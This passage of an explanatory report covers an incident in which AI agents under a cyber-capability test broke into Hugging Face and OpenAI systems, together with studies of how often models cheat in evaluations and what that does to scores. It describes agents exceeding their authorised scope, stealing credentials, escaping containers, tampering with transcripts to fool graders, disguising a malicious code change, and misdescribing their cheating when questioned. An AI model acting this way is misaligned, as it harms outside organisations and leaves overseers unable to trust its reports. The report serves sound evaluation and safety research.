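At 16:07 UTC, an agent got past a second barrier by making a processing server run a command hidden in uploaded material, which the server should have treated only as data. Another agent then wrote a program to control such servers remotely, and the attack spread. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle datasets.

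The next barrier, between a worker and the machine it ran on, failed on at least one machine, giving an agent full control there. The workers could also obtain credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's network. Around midnight, an agent used one of these credentials to list about 54 connected systems and to look through a cluster (a group of machines managed together) with an administrator's view of its contents. Early on July 12, agents created new containers in two other clusters, and at least one of these containers had access to the machine it ran on. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters.

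Once inside, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, code storage and staff messaging system. They also found a key to its virtual private network, which lets staff reach internal systems remotely. Hugging Face limited access to its source code partly by network location, but the agents got past this restriction by using the key to connect the hijacked CyberGym container to the private network. Shortly after midnight on July 13, they downloaded four private code repositories.

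Agents also changed a private repository and submitted a draft proposal to add the change to the main code. This triggered one of Hugging Face's automatic checks, which ran code that sent a signal to the agents. The proposal was closed before the change could reach any released software. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

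The attack began to shrink around 01:30 on July 12, when many agents stopped at once, including several of the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs before they had used up their budgets. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, some mistook the lost connection for a technical fault and decided to wait.

The agents were still active inside OpenAI's network. On the morning of July 13, they again became administrators of the mirror by exploiting another unknown flaw, which let them run code on it and steal the key it used to confirm users' permissions. On July 19, other agents used material these agents had left behind to break further into OpenAI's own systems.

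### What the agents reached and what they took

Hugging Face first described the intrusion on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous agent system operating through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and said the model behind it was unknown. The company's later timeline, as Schneier quotes it, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which investigators recovered mainly from logs on the hijacked CyberGym container. It refers to "the agent" throughout. The many agents involved could easily have looked like a single attacker because they shared tools and worked from the same outside container.

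The agents had access to much more customer data than they are known to have opened. According to the later timeline, they opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only other customer records they read were technical data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software packages. Its own losses were more serious, because the agents had taken private code and many of the credentials that protected its systems.

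OpenAI's technical report names two private benchmark files that agents downloaded. One was a 16 MB archive, which an agent encrypted, split into five parts and placed in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The other was a 731 MB file from a user's account. Agents copied this file to the hijacked container, then brought the stolen copy into OpenAI's test environment through the same mirror that had let requests out.

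Both files belonged to CyberGym, but the agents were being tested on ExploitGym. The two benchmarks are closely related, because Wang and colleagues built most of ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs from CyberGym's collection. In CyberGym, an agent has to reproduce a flaw, usually by finding an input that triggers it, whereas agents taking ExploitGym are given such an input at the start. A correct CyberGym answer would therefore leave most of an ExploitGym task still to do.

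In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI said that the models had broken in to obtain "test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". The files named in the later technical report only partly support that description. They may have held other useful material, such as records of earlier attempts, but the report gives no sign that the agents obtained a set of working ExploitGym attacks.

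### The two models

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it can't rule out a small contribution from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger share of the activity on the board than of the attack. It produced 122, or about 10%, of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board.

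The internal research model is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things, and says it never meant to release the model. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, all for research. Agents running the model started the board, found the 14 credentials and carried out the main chain of break-ins at Hugging Face.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public, but OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. Its agents played a smaller part in the attack. One repeated the method for running code on a Hugging Face worker but could not get into the wider cluster. Another took a credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset used for testing models. A third copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

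These agents could use tools and credentials that others had already found, so their actions provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have broken in without that help. Their actions do show that a publicly released model with reduced safeguards would join an attack already under way.

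## Did the agents in that incident want the answers or the scorer?

On July 21, one day after linking its agents to the intrusion, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had inferred that Hugging Face might host one. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research came to a different conclusion. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answer keys.

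The agents were reward hacking on either account, but the difference matters for test design. If agents break in to steal solutions, testers can give them less reason to do so by keeping solutions out of reach. If METR is right, that would have helped little here, because the agents could already produce the flags.

Both organisations infer the agents' motives from their messages and chains of thought. The reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour, but they are the most direct evidence available.

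### Flags the agents were afraid to submit

Within an hour of the first message on the board, an agent suggested how to predict ExploitGym's flags. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the prediction. METR estimates that within four hours, agents had a cheat that worked for every task.

Besides the ExploitGym paper, the agents' instructions gave them reason to expect a judge that would reject such a flag. The instructions told them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents began to call the scorer "causal" because they expected it to trace how they had obtained the flag. They warned newcomers not to look at the predicted flag for the newcomers' own task.

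OpenAI confirmed in August that its grader made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score. The agents' mistake was understandable, given the instructions and the paper. It also explains why they wanted to see the scorer's code, which might have shown them what the judge checked for and how to satisfy it.

A stolen solution could still have helped an agent whose task was possible, because a working attack through the intended flaw would also have satisfied the judge the agent imagined. But many agents on the board were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no such solution to steal.

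OpenAI's August explanation contains parts of both accounts. In its blog post, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag and that, in many cases, their beliefs about the grader kept them working on the attack. Its technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and separately describes efforts to hide cheating from the grader. METR's findings partly informed OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's partial agreement with them is not fully independent confirmation.

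### What 100 agents gave as their reasons

METR studied why agents joined the attack by looking at the 100 that joined during the busiest hour for joining, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11. By then, an agent had made a Hugging Face server return private settings, but none had run its own code there. METR had AI agents read the transcripts and tag every reason they detected, so each agent that joined could receive several tags.

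| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Obtain the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever opportunities turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

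The top two figures add up to 186, so at least 86 of the 100 agents had both tags. Part of the overlap comes from the records of other agents' runs. A record of a successful run might show both a working attack and what the scorer had accepted. METR's tag for solutions includes these records regardless of why the agent wanted them, so fewer than 89 agents may have been looking for answers to copy.

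The AI analysis also assigned each agent a primary motive. This was understanding the scorer or getting its source code for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully. If just over 15 agents in the larger group belonged in the smaller one, the order would reverse.

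The sample also covers only about a seventh of the roughly 700 attackers, and all the agents in it joined when the board was already full of plans for fooling the scorer. Agents that joined earlier or later may have had different reasons.

Some individual cases fit OpenAI's explanation better. According to OpenAI, the agent that took over the CyberGym application on July 9 had been looking for ExploitGym solutions. It searched the application for an earlier run that had solved its task, but found nothing useful.

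Other agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. The agent that first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden records of other agents' attempts at its task. It knew that another agent had searched one such collection without success, but reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. It also had a large budget left and thought it could help the other agents.

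The board's main coordinator had the more ambitious hope of replacing the programs its agents were supposed to attack with easier versions they had built. It thought Hugging Face's systems might be involved in supplying the originals, which might let the agents swap in their own. The coordinator considered a connection unlikely but assigned agents to look for one. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. METR could not work out why some agents believed in the connection.

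Many agents did not choose sharply between the answers and the scorer. They expected Hugging Face to hold something related to the test and would probably have used whatever they found. Still, their work before the attack favours METR's emphasis, since much of it was about how to make a flag they already had look legitimate.

The agents' attempts at concealment support the same conclusion. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier counts with looser criteria came to about 50%. In every case METR saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks that blocked their next step, but rarely about hiding from people. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that gave a harmless-looking description to a malicious code change at Hugging Face.

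### What the agents wrote about the rules

A mistaken belief that Hugging Face was a permitted target is unlikely to be the main reason the agents attacked it, although ExploitGym does ask agents to attack software. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that the attack was part of its task. Many wrote that it was not. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The sample is too small to show how common this awareness was among all 700 attackers.

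Some agents refused. METR describes one that noticed another agent uploading malicious datasets, called the activity malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes several others, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI does not say how many agents refused, but more than 90% of the board's established users joined the attack, so few of that group can have refused.

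More often, an agent with ethical concerns ruled out some actions but continued with others. One found that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided against this because of the "huge ethical risks", in METR's paraphrase, but kept using its other stolen credentials.

Agents were also reluctant to deceive a person directly. One found email credentials in the hijacked CyberGym container and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system) and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. Judging by its handle, the agent that vetoed it was the same one that had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials and made the server return its private settings, so it was apparently still willing to break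 into a company's servers.

Messages on the board could also lead an agent to set aside its objections. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it had no authorisation to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no more right to approve the action than it did.

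METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking. It found ten possible cases and judged three to six of them genuine. None of those agents tried to contact anyone. One had found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." It did not look for a way to report what it had found, though agents with internet access could probably have found one. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, which only other agents read.

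### The break-in at OpenAI on July 19

After Hugging Face shut the agents out, other agents went further into OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container running the package mirror and take control of the host machine. In a separate run that day, agents used material left behind by earlier attackers to regain administrator access to the mirror. These agents ran on another internal model. It was from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

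Agents also gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They created public connection points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal test systems to the internet. OpenAI found that none of this contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some of the activity was aimed at the test itself. One agent took over the connection points of the program it was supposed to attack, and other agents were also connecting to them. At 17:34 UTC, agents captured a flag by exploiting a memory flaw, and OpenAI records this as solving the intended challenge. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs.

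The takeover of the connection points shows that at least one agent was still interfering with the test. It is weak evidence of what the Hugging Face attackers wanted a week earlier, especially because agents running a different model carried out some of the July 19 activity.

### How much METR could see

METR could not investigate the events of July 19 because OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so METR's findings about motive apply to this attack and not to OpenAI's agents in general.

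OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But OpenAI allowed only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought in METR's private version. Many of the others are paraphrased, so outside readers cannot check them against the original wording.

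METR took no payment for the work, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI restricted access to the internal research model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about motive. They could otherwise have repeated the test and told some agents that no judge would read their transcripts. If those agents had submitted their predicted flags and stopped, while the others kept looking for a way round the judge, the case that fear of the judge drove the attack would be much stronger. Instead, METR had to rely on the reasons the agents wrote down.

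METR also had little time. It spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30% of the agent activity related to the attack. METR received a nearly complete set on August 15, eleven days before it published its report.

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. For example, its account of the code change at Hugging Face did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR worries that such summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was. The 60% and 30% figures depend heavily on the model's judgement. The finding that agents had the flags and feared a judge is better supported, because it also appears in messages on the board and OpenAI accepts it.

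The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had altered some of the records of their commands or the results. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This appears to conflict with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave METR. The altered records make it harder to establish what an agent did. They are less of an obstacle to establishing why, because METR found no sign that agents had tried to disguise their chains of thought.

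## How often do agents cheat in tests, and what does it do to the scores?

The agents in METR's transcripts had joined a message board full of plans for cheating, so the transcripts cannot show how often agents cheat in ordinary tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure this with five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that all five tried to cheat.

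### AISI's five models

AISI used capture-the-flag tasks and defined cheating as any shortcut that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. It did not prompt the models to cheat, and it does not treat such cheating as proof that a model meant to deceive.

The rates come from a chart AISI published with the study. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model. With that many runs, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

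AISI counted cases of cheating with a language model that checked the full record of each run. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases.

Agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software for leaked answers, and attacked systems other than the target, sometimes including the machine they were running on. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) also lists guessed answers and attempts to get round the sandbox's network restrictions. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while the Claude models were more inclined to bypass sandbox restrictions.

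AISI's text does not give the share of attempts that reached outside the sandbox. Adding up the categories would not produce that figure, because an agent could try several methods in one run, and a web search may have used a connection that the sandbox allowed. No model was detected cheating in more than 14.1% of its runs, so that is also the upper limit for detected attempts to leave the sandbox.

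One agent certainly reached outside the sandbox, during a task that AISI had made impossible by misconfiguring it. The agent kept looking for a shortcut, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert. The agent did no damage and obtained no data, but AISI says the attempt could have worked on less secure systems.

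### How the models described their own cheating

AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. Asking a model is therefore no substitute for reading the transcript. AISI accepts that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a lie.

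The chain of thought also did not reliably reveal cheating. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write before each step, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning gave no sign that the model was doing anything unauthorised. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

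Models that considered the rules did not always follow them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a particular interface would break the rules, then took a different prohibited action.

AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. As far as AISI knows, no model has achieved a published score through undetected cheating. This is some reassurance, but there is no way to count cheating that both the monitor and the staff missed.

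### CAISI's search through old transcripts

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for cheating in transcripts it already had. Three language models read each transcript, together with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently produced a pass.

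Hamin and Edelman report much lower rates than AISI does. Their figures are the share of transcripts in which an agent passed by cheating, and they are also lower bounds.

| Benchmark | How agents passed | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---:|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
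| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a known security flaw. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to send the server into an endless loop, but it flooded the server with data instead. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so the model passed.

These averages combine models with different rates. All five cases in which an agent disabled checks or tailored its code to the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was about 1%. Several models found loopholes in a few of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and those few tasks account for much of the 4.8% rate on that benchmark. CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied between benchmarks.

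Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI checked the Cybench transcripts of 14 models for guessing. All 14 had tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited the tests, but the scorer restored the originals before marking the work.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks, once per task under each of three sets of instructions. When the instructions included no rules about cheating, agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3%.

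CAISI's figure counts only passes that an agent got by cheating, while the 33.0% also includes failed attempts. Of the 506 runs without rules, 78 (15.4%) both passed and contained signs of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit by Stein, Brown and others that put the rate on Cybench at 3.4% of successful runs. The matching figure for Kouremetis and colleagues is 37.1%, or 78 of the 210 runs that passed.

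Even 15.4% is about 50 times CAISI's rate. CAISI's agents reached the web through general programming tools, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them dedicated web search tools. They also counted a search for a contest's name or a published solution as cheating, even if the agent found nothing useful. In some of the 78 passes, therefore, the agent may have solved the task itself after a failed search.

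They suggest that other evaluators' rules against cheating may explain part of the difference. Such rules are unlikely to explain the gap with CAISI, though. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its Cybench instructions had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

Instructions do have a large effect, though. Under Kouremetis and colleagues' standard rule, which told agents to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer, attempts fell to 18.6% of runs. A stricter version that listed prohibited actions and warned of automatic failure reduced them to 8.5%. AISI also tested three of the models, so their rates in the two studies can be compared.

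| Model | AISI | Kouremetis: no rules | Standard rule | Strict rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

These figures all count attempts as a share of runs, yet GPT-5.4's rate ranges from under 9% to over 56%. Opus 4.7 cheated less often than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests but twice as often in Kouremetis and colleagues' tests without rules. Kouremetis and colleagues based each figure on only 23 runs, so a single run changes it by more than four percentage points.

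The amount of cheating also depends on which tools agents have. Among the runs without rules, 161 of the 167 with a cheating attempt involved web search. Blocking the web would probably have greatly reduced the cheating recorded for the same models, though some agents might have turned to other methods. Evaluators do not always know which tools agents have, as the unnoticed internet connection in the Kimi K3 test showed.

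The choice of tasks can affect the cheating rate just as much. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an earlier METR study in which models reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

The reported rate of cheating depends on whether a study counts runs or tasks. Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks five times and cheats on one attempt at each. It has cheated in 20% of its runs but on 100% of the tasks, and a headline could correctly use either figure.

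Percentages can also mislead because runs aren't always independent. In the test behind AISI's incident report, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, and nine of those 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. But some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind, so one agent's behaviour affected later runs.

Figures from December 2026 show an even wider spread between models. The AI safety firm Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% of tests of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (reported in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

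Gray Swan gave the models the same scenarios, so its results are better for comparing Astra with Gemini than with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 12.6% comes from AISI's hacking tests. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was using, which AISI's study would not have covered. A low rate can also be ambiguous. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that future models showing much less bad behaviour might have learned to evade detection.

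### What cheating adds to a score

Suppose a model can solve 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If it finds the answers to 10% of the other 60, it passes six more and scores 46%.

If a model can solve a share *s* of the tasks and finds the answers to a share *c* of the rest, its score is *s* + *c*(1 − *s*). The second term is the inflation, and it is largest for models that can solve few tasks. With *c* at 10%, a model that can solve 10% of the tasks scores 19%, almost double its real ability, while a model that can solve 80% scores 82%.

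Cheating can also change how models rank. A model that solves 44 tasks honestly would rank below one that solves 40 and looks up the answers to six more. NIST points out that uncorrected cheating penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

The cheating rate does not measure how much a score is inflated, because an agent may look up answers it does not need. If the model in the example also looks up the answers to ten of the 40 tasks it could have solved itself, it cheats on 16 tasks instead of six, but its score is still 46%.

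Something like this seems to have happened in Kouremetis and colleagues' experiment. Without rules, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of 23 tasks, but only eight of those passes were clean, meaning they showed no signs of cheating. Under the standard rule it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks without rules, two of them cleanly, and 11 under the standard rule, nine of them cleanly. Chance can easily change a model's result by about four tasks between runs, but not by 12, the increase in Opus 4.8's clean passes.

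Without rules, the models scored an average of 41.5%, or 26.1% after removing passes with signs of cheating. Under the standard rule, they solved an average of 36.0% of the tasks cleanly, so the 41.5% score probably overstated what they could do by closer to five or six percentage points than 15. Kouremetis and colleagues, however, attribute the whole gap of about 15 points between the first two scores to cheating.

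### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR had a much larger problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

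| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. The highest is also far longer than any of the tasks, so METR had to extrapolate well beyond what the model had attempted. Dropping the cheated runs left no data for several long tasks, which were especially informative because they help show where the model starts to fail.

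METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of this model. It used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This conclusion depends partly on evidence from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

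### Fail, drop or rerun

The invented benchmark shows how each treatment can go wrong. In both versions below, the model can solve 40 of the 100 tasks.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Looks up only the 6 answers it needs | Also looks up 10 it could have solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as passes | 46% | 46% |
| Count as failures | 40% | 30% |
| Drop | 42.6% | 35.7% |
| Rerun with the answers out of reach | 40% | 40% |

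Counting cheated runs as failures understates a model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. This is a serious drawback in a test of dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator needs to know what the model could do without cheating. Failing a model for breaking the rules is easier to defend when the test measures how useful the model is under those rules.

Dropping cheated runs gives a fair score only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample. If agents mainly cheat when they are stuck, dropping those runs removes the hard tasks and raises the score. If they cheat on tasks they could have solved, the score may fall. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when cheating affects many tasks. Discarding a few runs is reasonable when they can hardly change the result, but it can matter a great deal if they are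 the only attempts at the longest tasks.

Rerunning the flagged tasks gives the closest estimate of what the model could have done without cheating. When Anthropic reran the flagged BrowseComp tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by about a quarter of a percentage point. Marking them all as failures would have lowered it by almost one point.

Blocking an agent's route to the answers can also block legitimate help. CAISI found agents using the internet to install software, consult documentation and look up the factors of large numbers in cryptography tasks. If an evaluator blocks all of these uses, the new run may understate the model's ability. Repeating a task until the agent happens not to cheat overstates it, because this favours runs in which the agent did not get stuck.

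Every treatment also depends on finding the cheating. A missed case remains in the score as an honest pass, and under the strictest treatment a false alarm turns an honest pass into a failure. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of clean passes beside the ordinary score. They reviewed the documentation of the seven developers in their study and found that four had evaluated their models' hacking abilities, but none of them reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task.

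## Why do agents under test go looking for answers?

Measured cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, depending on the model, the tasks and the instructions, so a single cause is unlikely to explain them. Developers and researchers have proposed several causes. Some tasks cannot be solved honestly, and large budgets let agents keep trying for days. Training may have rewarded earlier cheating, or taught models to try to satisfy the grader. The instructions may also fail to rule out cheating. These causes can act together, as they probably did in the Hugging Face incident.

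### Tasks that nobody has solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model tested by OpenAI has answered correctly, despite many attempts. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The contrast is larger than those percentages suggest, because there were only 198 unsolved tasks, compared with 700 solved ones. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the exact ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

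Agents can have discussed very few of the solved tasks. Even if they discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, the total would be about 213, which would include only about 15 of the 700 solved tasks, or 2%.

This is a strong association, but it does not prove that impossible tasks made agents look for ways to cheat. Agents with impossible tasks may simply have had much more time to come across a message board. An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, while one with an impossible task may keep working until its budget runs out. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, successful runs took GPT-5.5 an average of 50 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview 55 minutes.

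Suppose, for illustration, that every agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour it runs, whether or not it is stuck. An agent that solves its task in an hour would have a 1% chance of finding the board, and one that runs for 48 hours would have a 38% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38). The second agent would be 38 times as likely to find the board just because it ran longer. A fairer test would compare agents that had been running for the same time, some with solvable tasks and some with unsolvable ones.

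The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence that being stuck mattered. The agent that started the main board asked for ideas only after concluding that the software flaw it was working on could not give it the flag. Another agent continued an attack that it knew was out of scope, and gave as a reason that its task was impossible. According to METR, stuck agents were drawn to the package mirror because ExploitGym's tasks use flaws in existing software. An agent that runs out of ideas will often think of downloading another version of the program or finding a published attack. The mirror was the obvious place to try, and the agents noticed one another there.

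Agents at other organisations have behaved similarly. OpenAI's research version of o1-preview retrieved its flag through the host machine after its target failed to start, and an agent at AISI tried to get into the institute's test systems during a task that the institute had misconfigured. But agents also look for answers when the task is not impossible. Poolside's coding agent read later fixes in the version history during ordinary software repairs, with no sign that it was stuck.

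### Why 22% is lower than the authors' estimate

According to METR, ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives a matching estimate that 60 to 70% are possible. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, about 269 to 359 would then be impossible, well above OpenAI's figure of 198.

The two figures probably measure different things. METR calls a task impossible if no attack can take over the program through the flaw named in the task. OpenAI counted tasks that no model had answered correctly, and an agent can get a correct flag through another flaw in the same program. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, 43% of GPT-5.5's flags and 31% of Mythos Preview's came from a different flaw.

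OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the judge that rejects flags obtained by an unintended route, so its count of solved tasks may include tasks solved that way. If it does, and if all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, then 71 to 161 of the tasks counted as solved are also impossible by the intended route. If some of the 198 are only very hard, that number is higher. This explanation fits the figures, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

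It also affects the 47-fold ratio, which compares unsolved tasks with solved ones rather than impossible tasks with possible ones. Some agents on the board may have had a task that was impossible as written but counted as solved because another agent had passed it by using a different flaw.

### What models do when they are stuck

Models react differently to a dead end. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often judged that a flaw was unusable and stopped early. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 minutes for the older Opus 4.6. Some other agents reached the same judgement and then searched the program for a new flaw.

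An agent that finds a new flaw in the target is still attacking the program it was given, which is much less serious than breaking into another company. But both start when the agent decides that the permitted approach won't work and looks for one that the task's instructions forbid.

Stopping early probably means solving fewer tasks. Opus 4.7 solved seven and Opus 4.6 solved 15, although Opus 4.7 is the newer model. A developer that wants high scores, or useful agents, therefore has a reason to train models not to give up. A model that stops early on one benchmark can also still cheat on others. Opus 4.7 often tried to cheat when Kouremetis and colleagues gave it web search and no rules against cheating.

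### More time to look

OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different reasoning budgets, which limit how much a model can write while working out what to do. Some budgets were far larger than any available in OpenAI's products. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also reports that its agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more clearly forbidden methods as they went on.

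This comparison is better evidence of cause than the figures on unsolved tasks, because OpenAI chose the budgets and an agent could not get a larger one by getting stuck. It would be close to an experiment if OpenAI had assigned the budgets at random and used the same models and tasks at every level, but its report does not say that it did.

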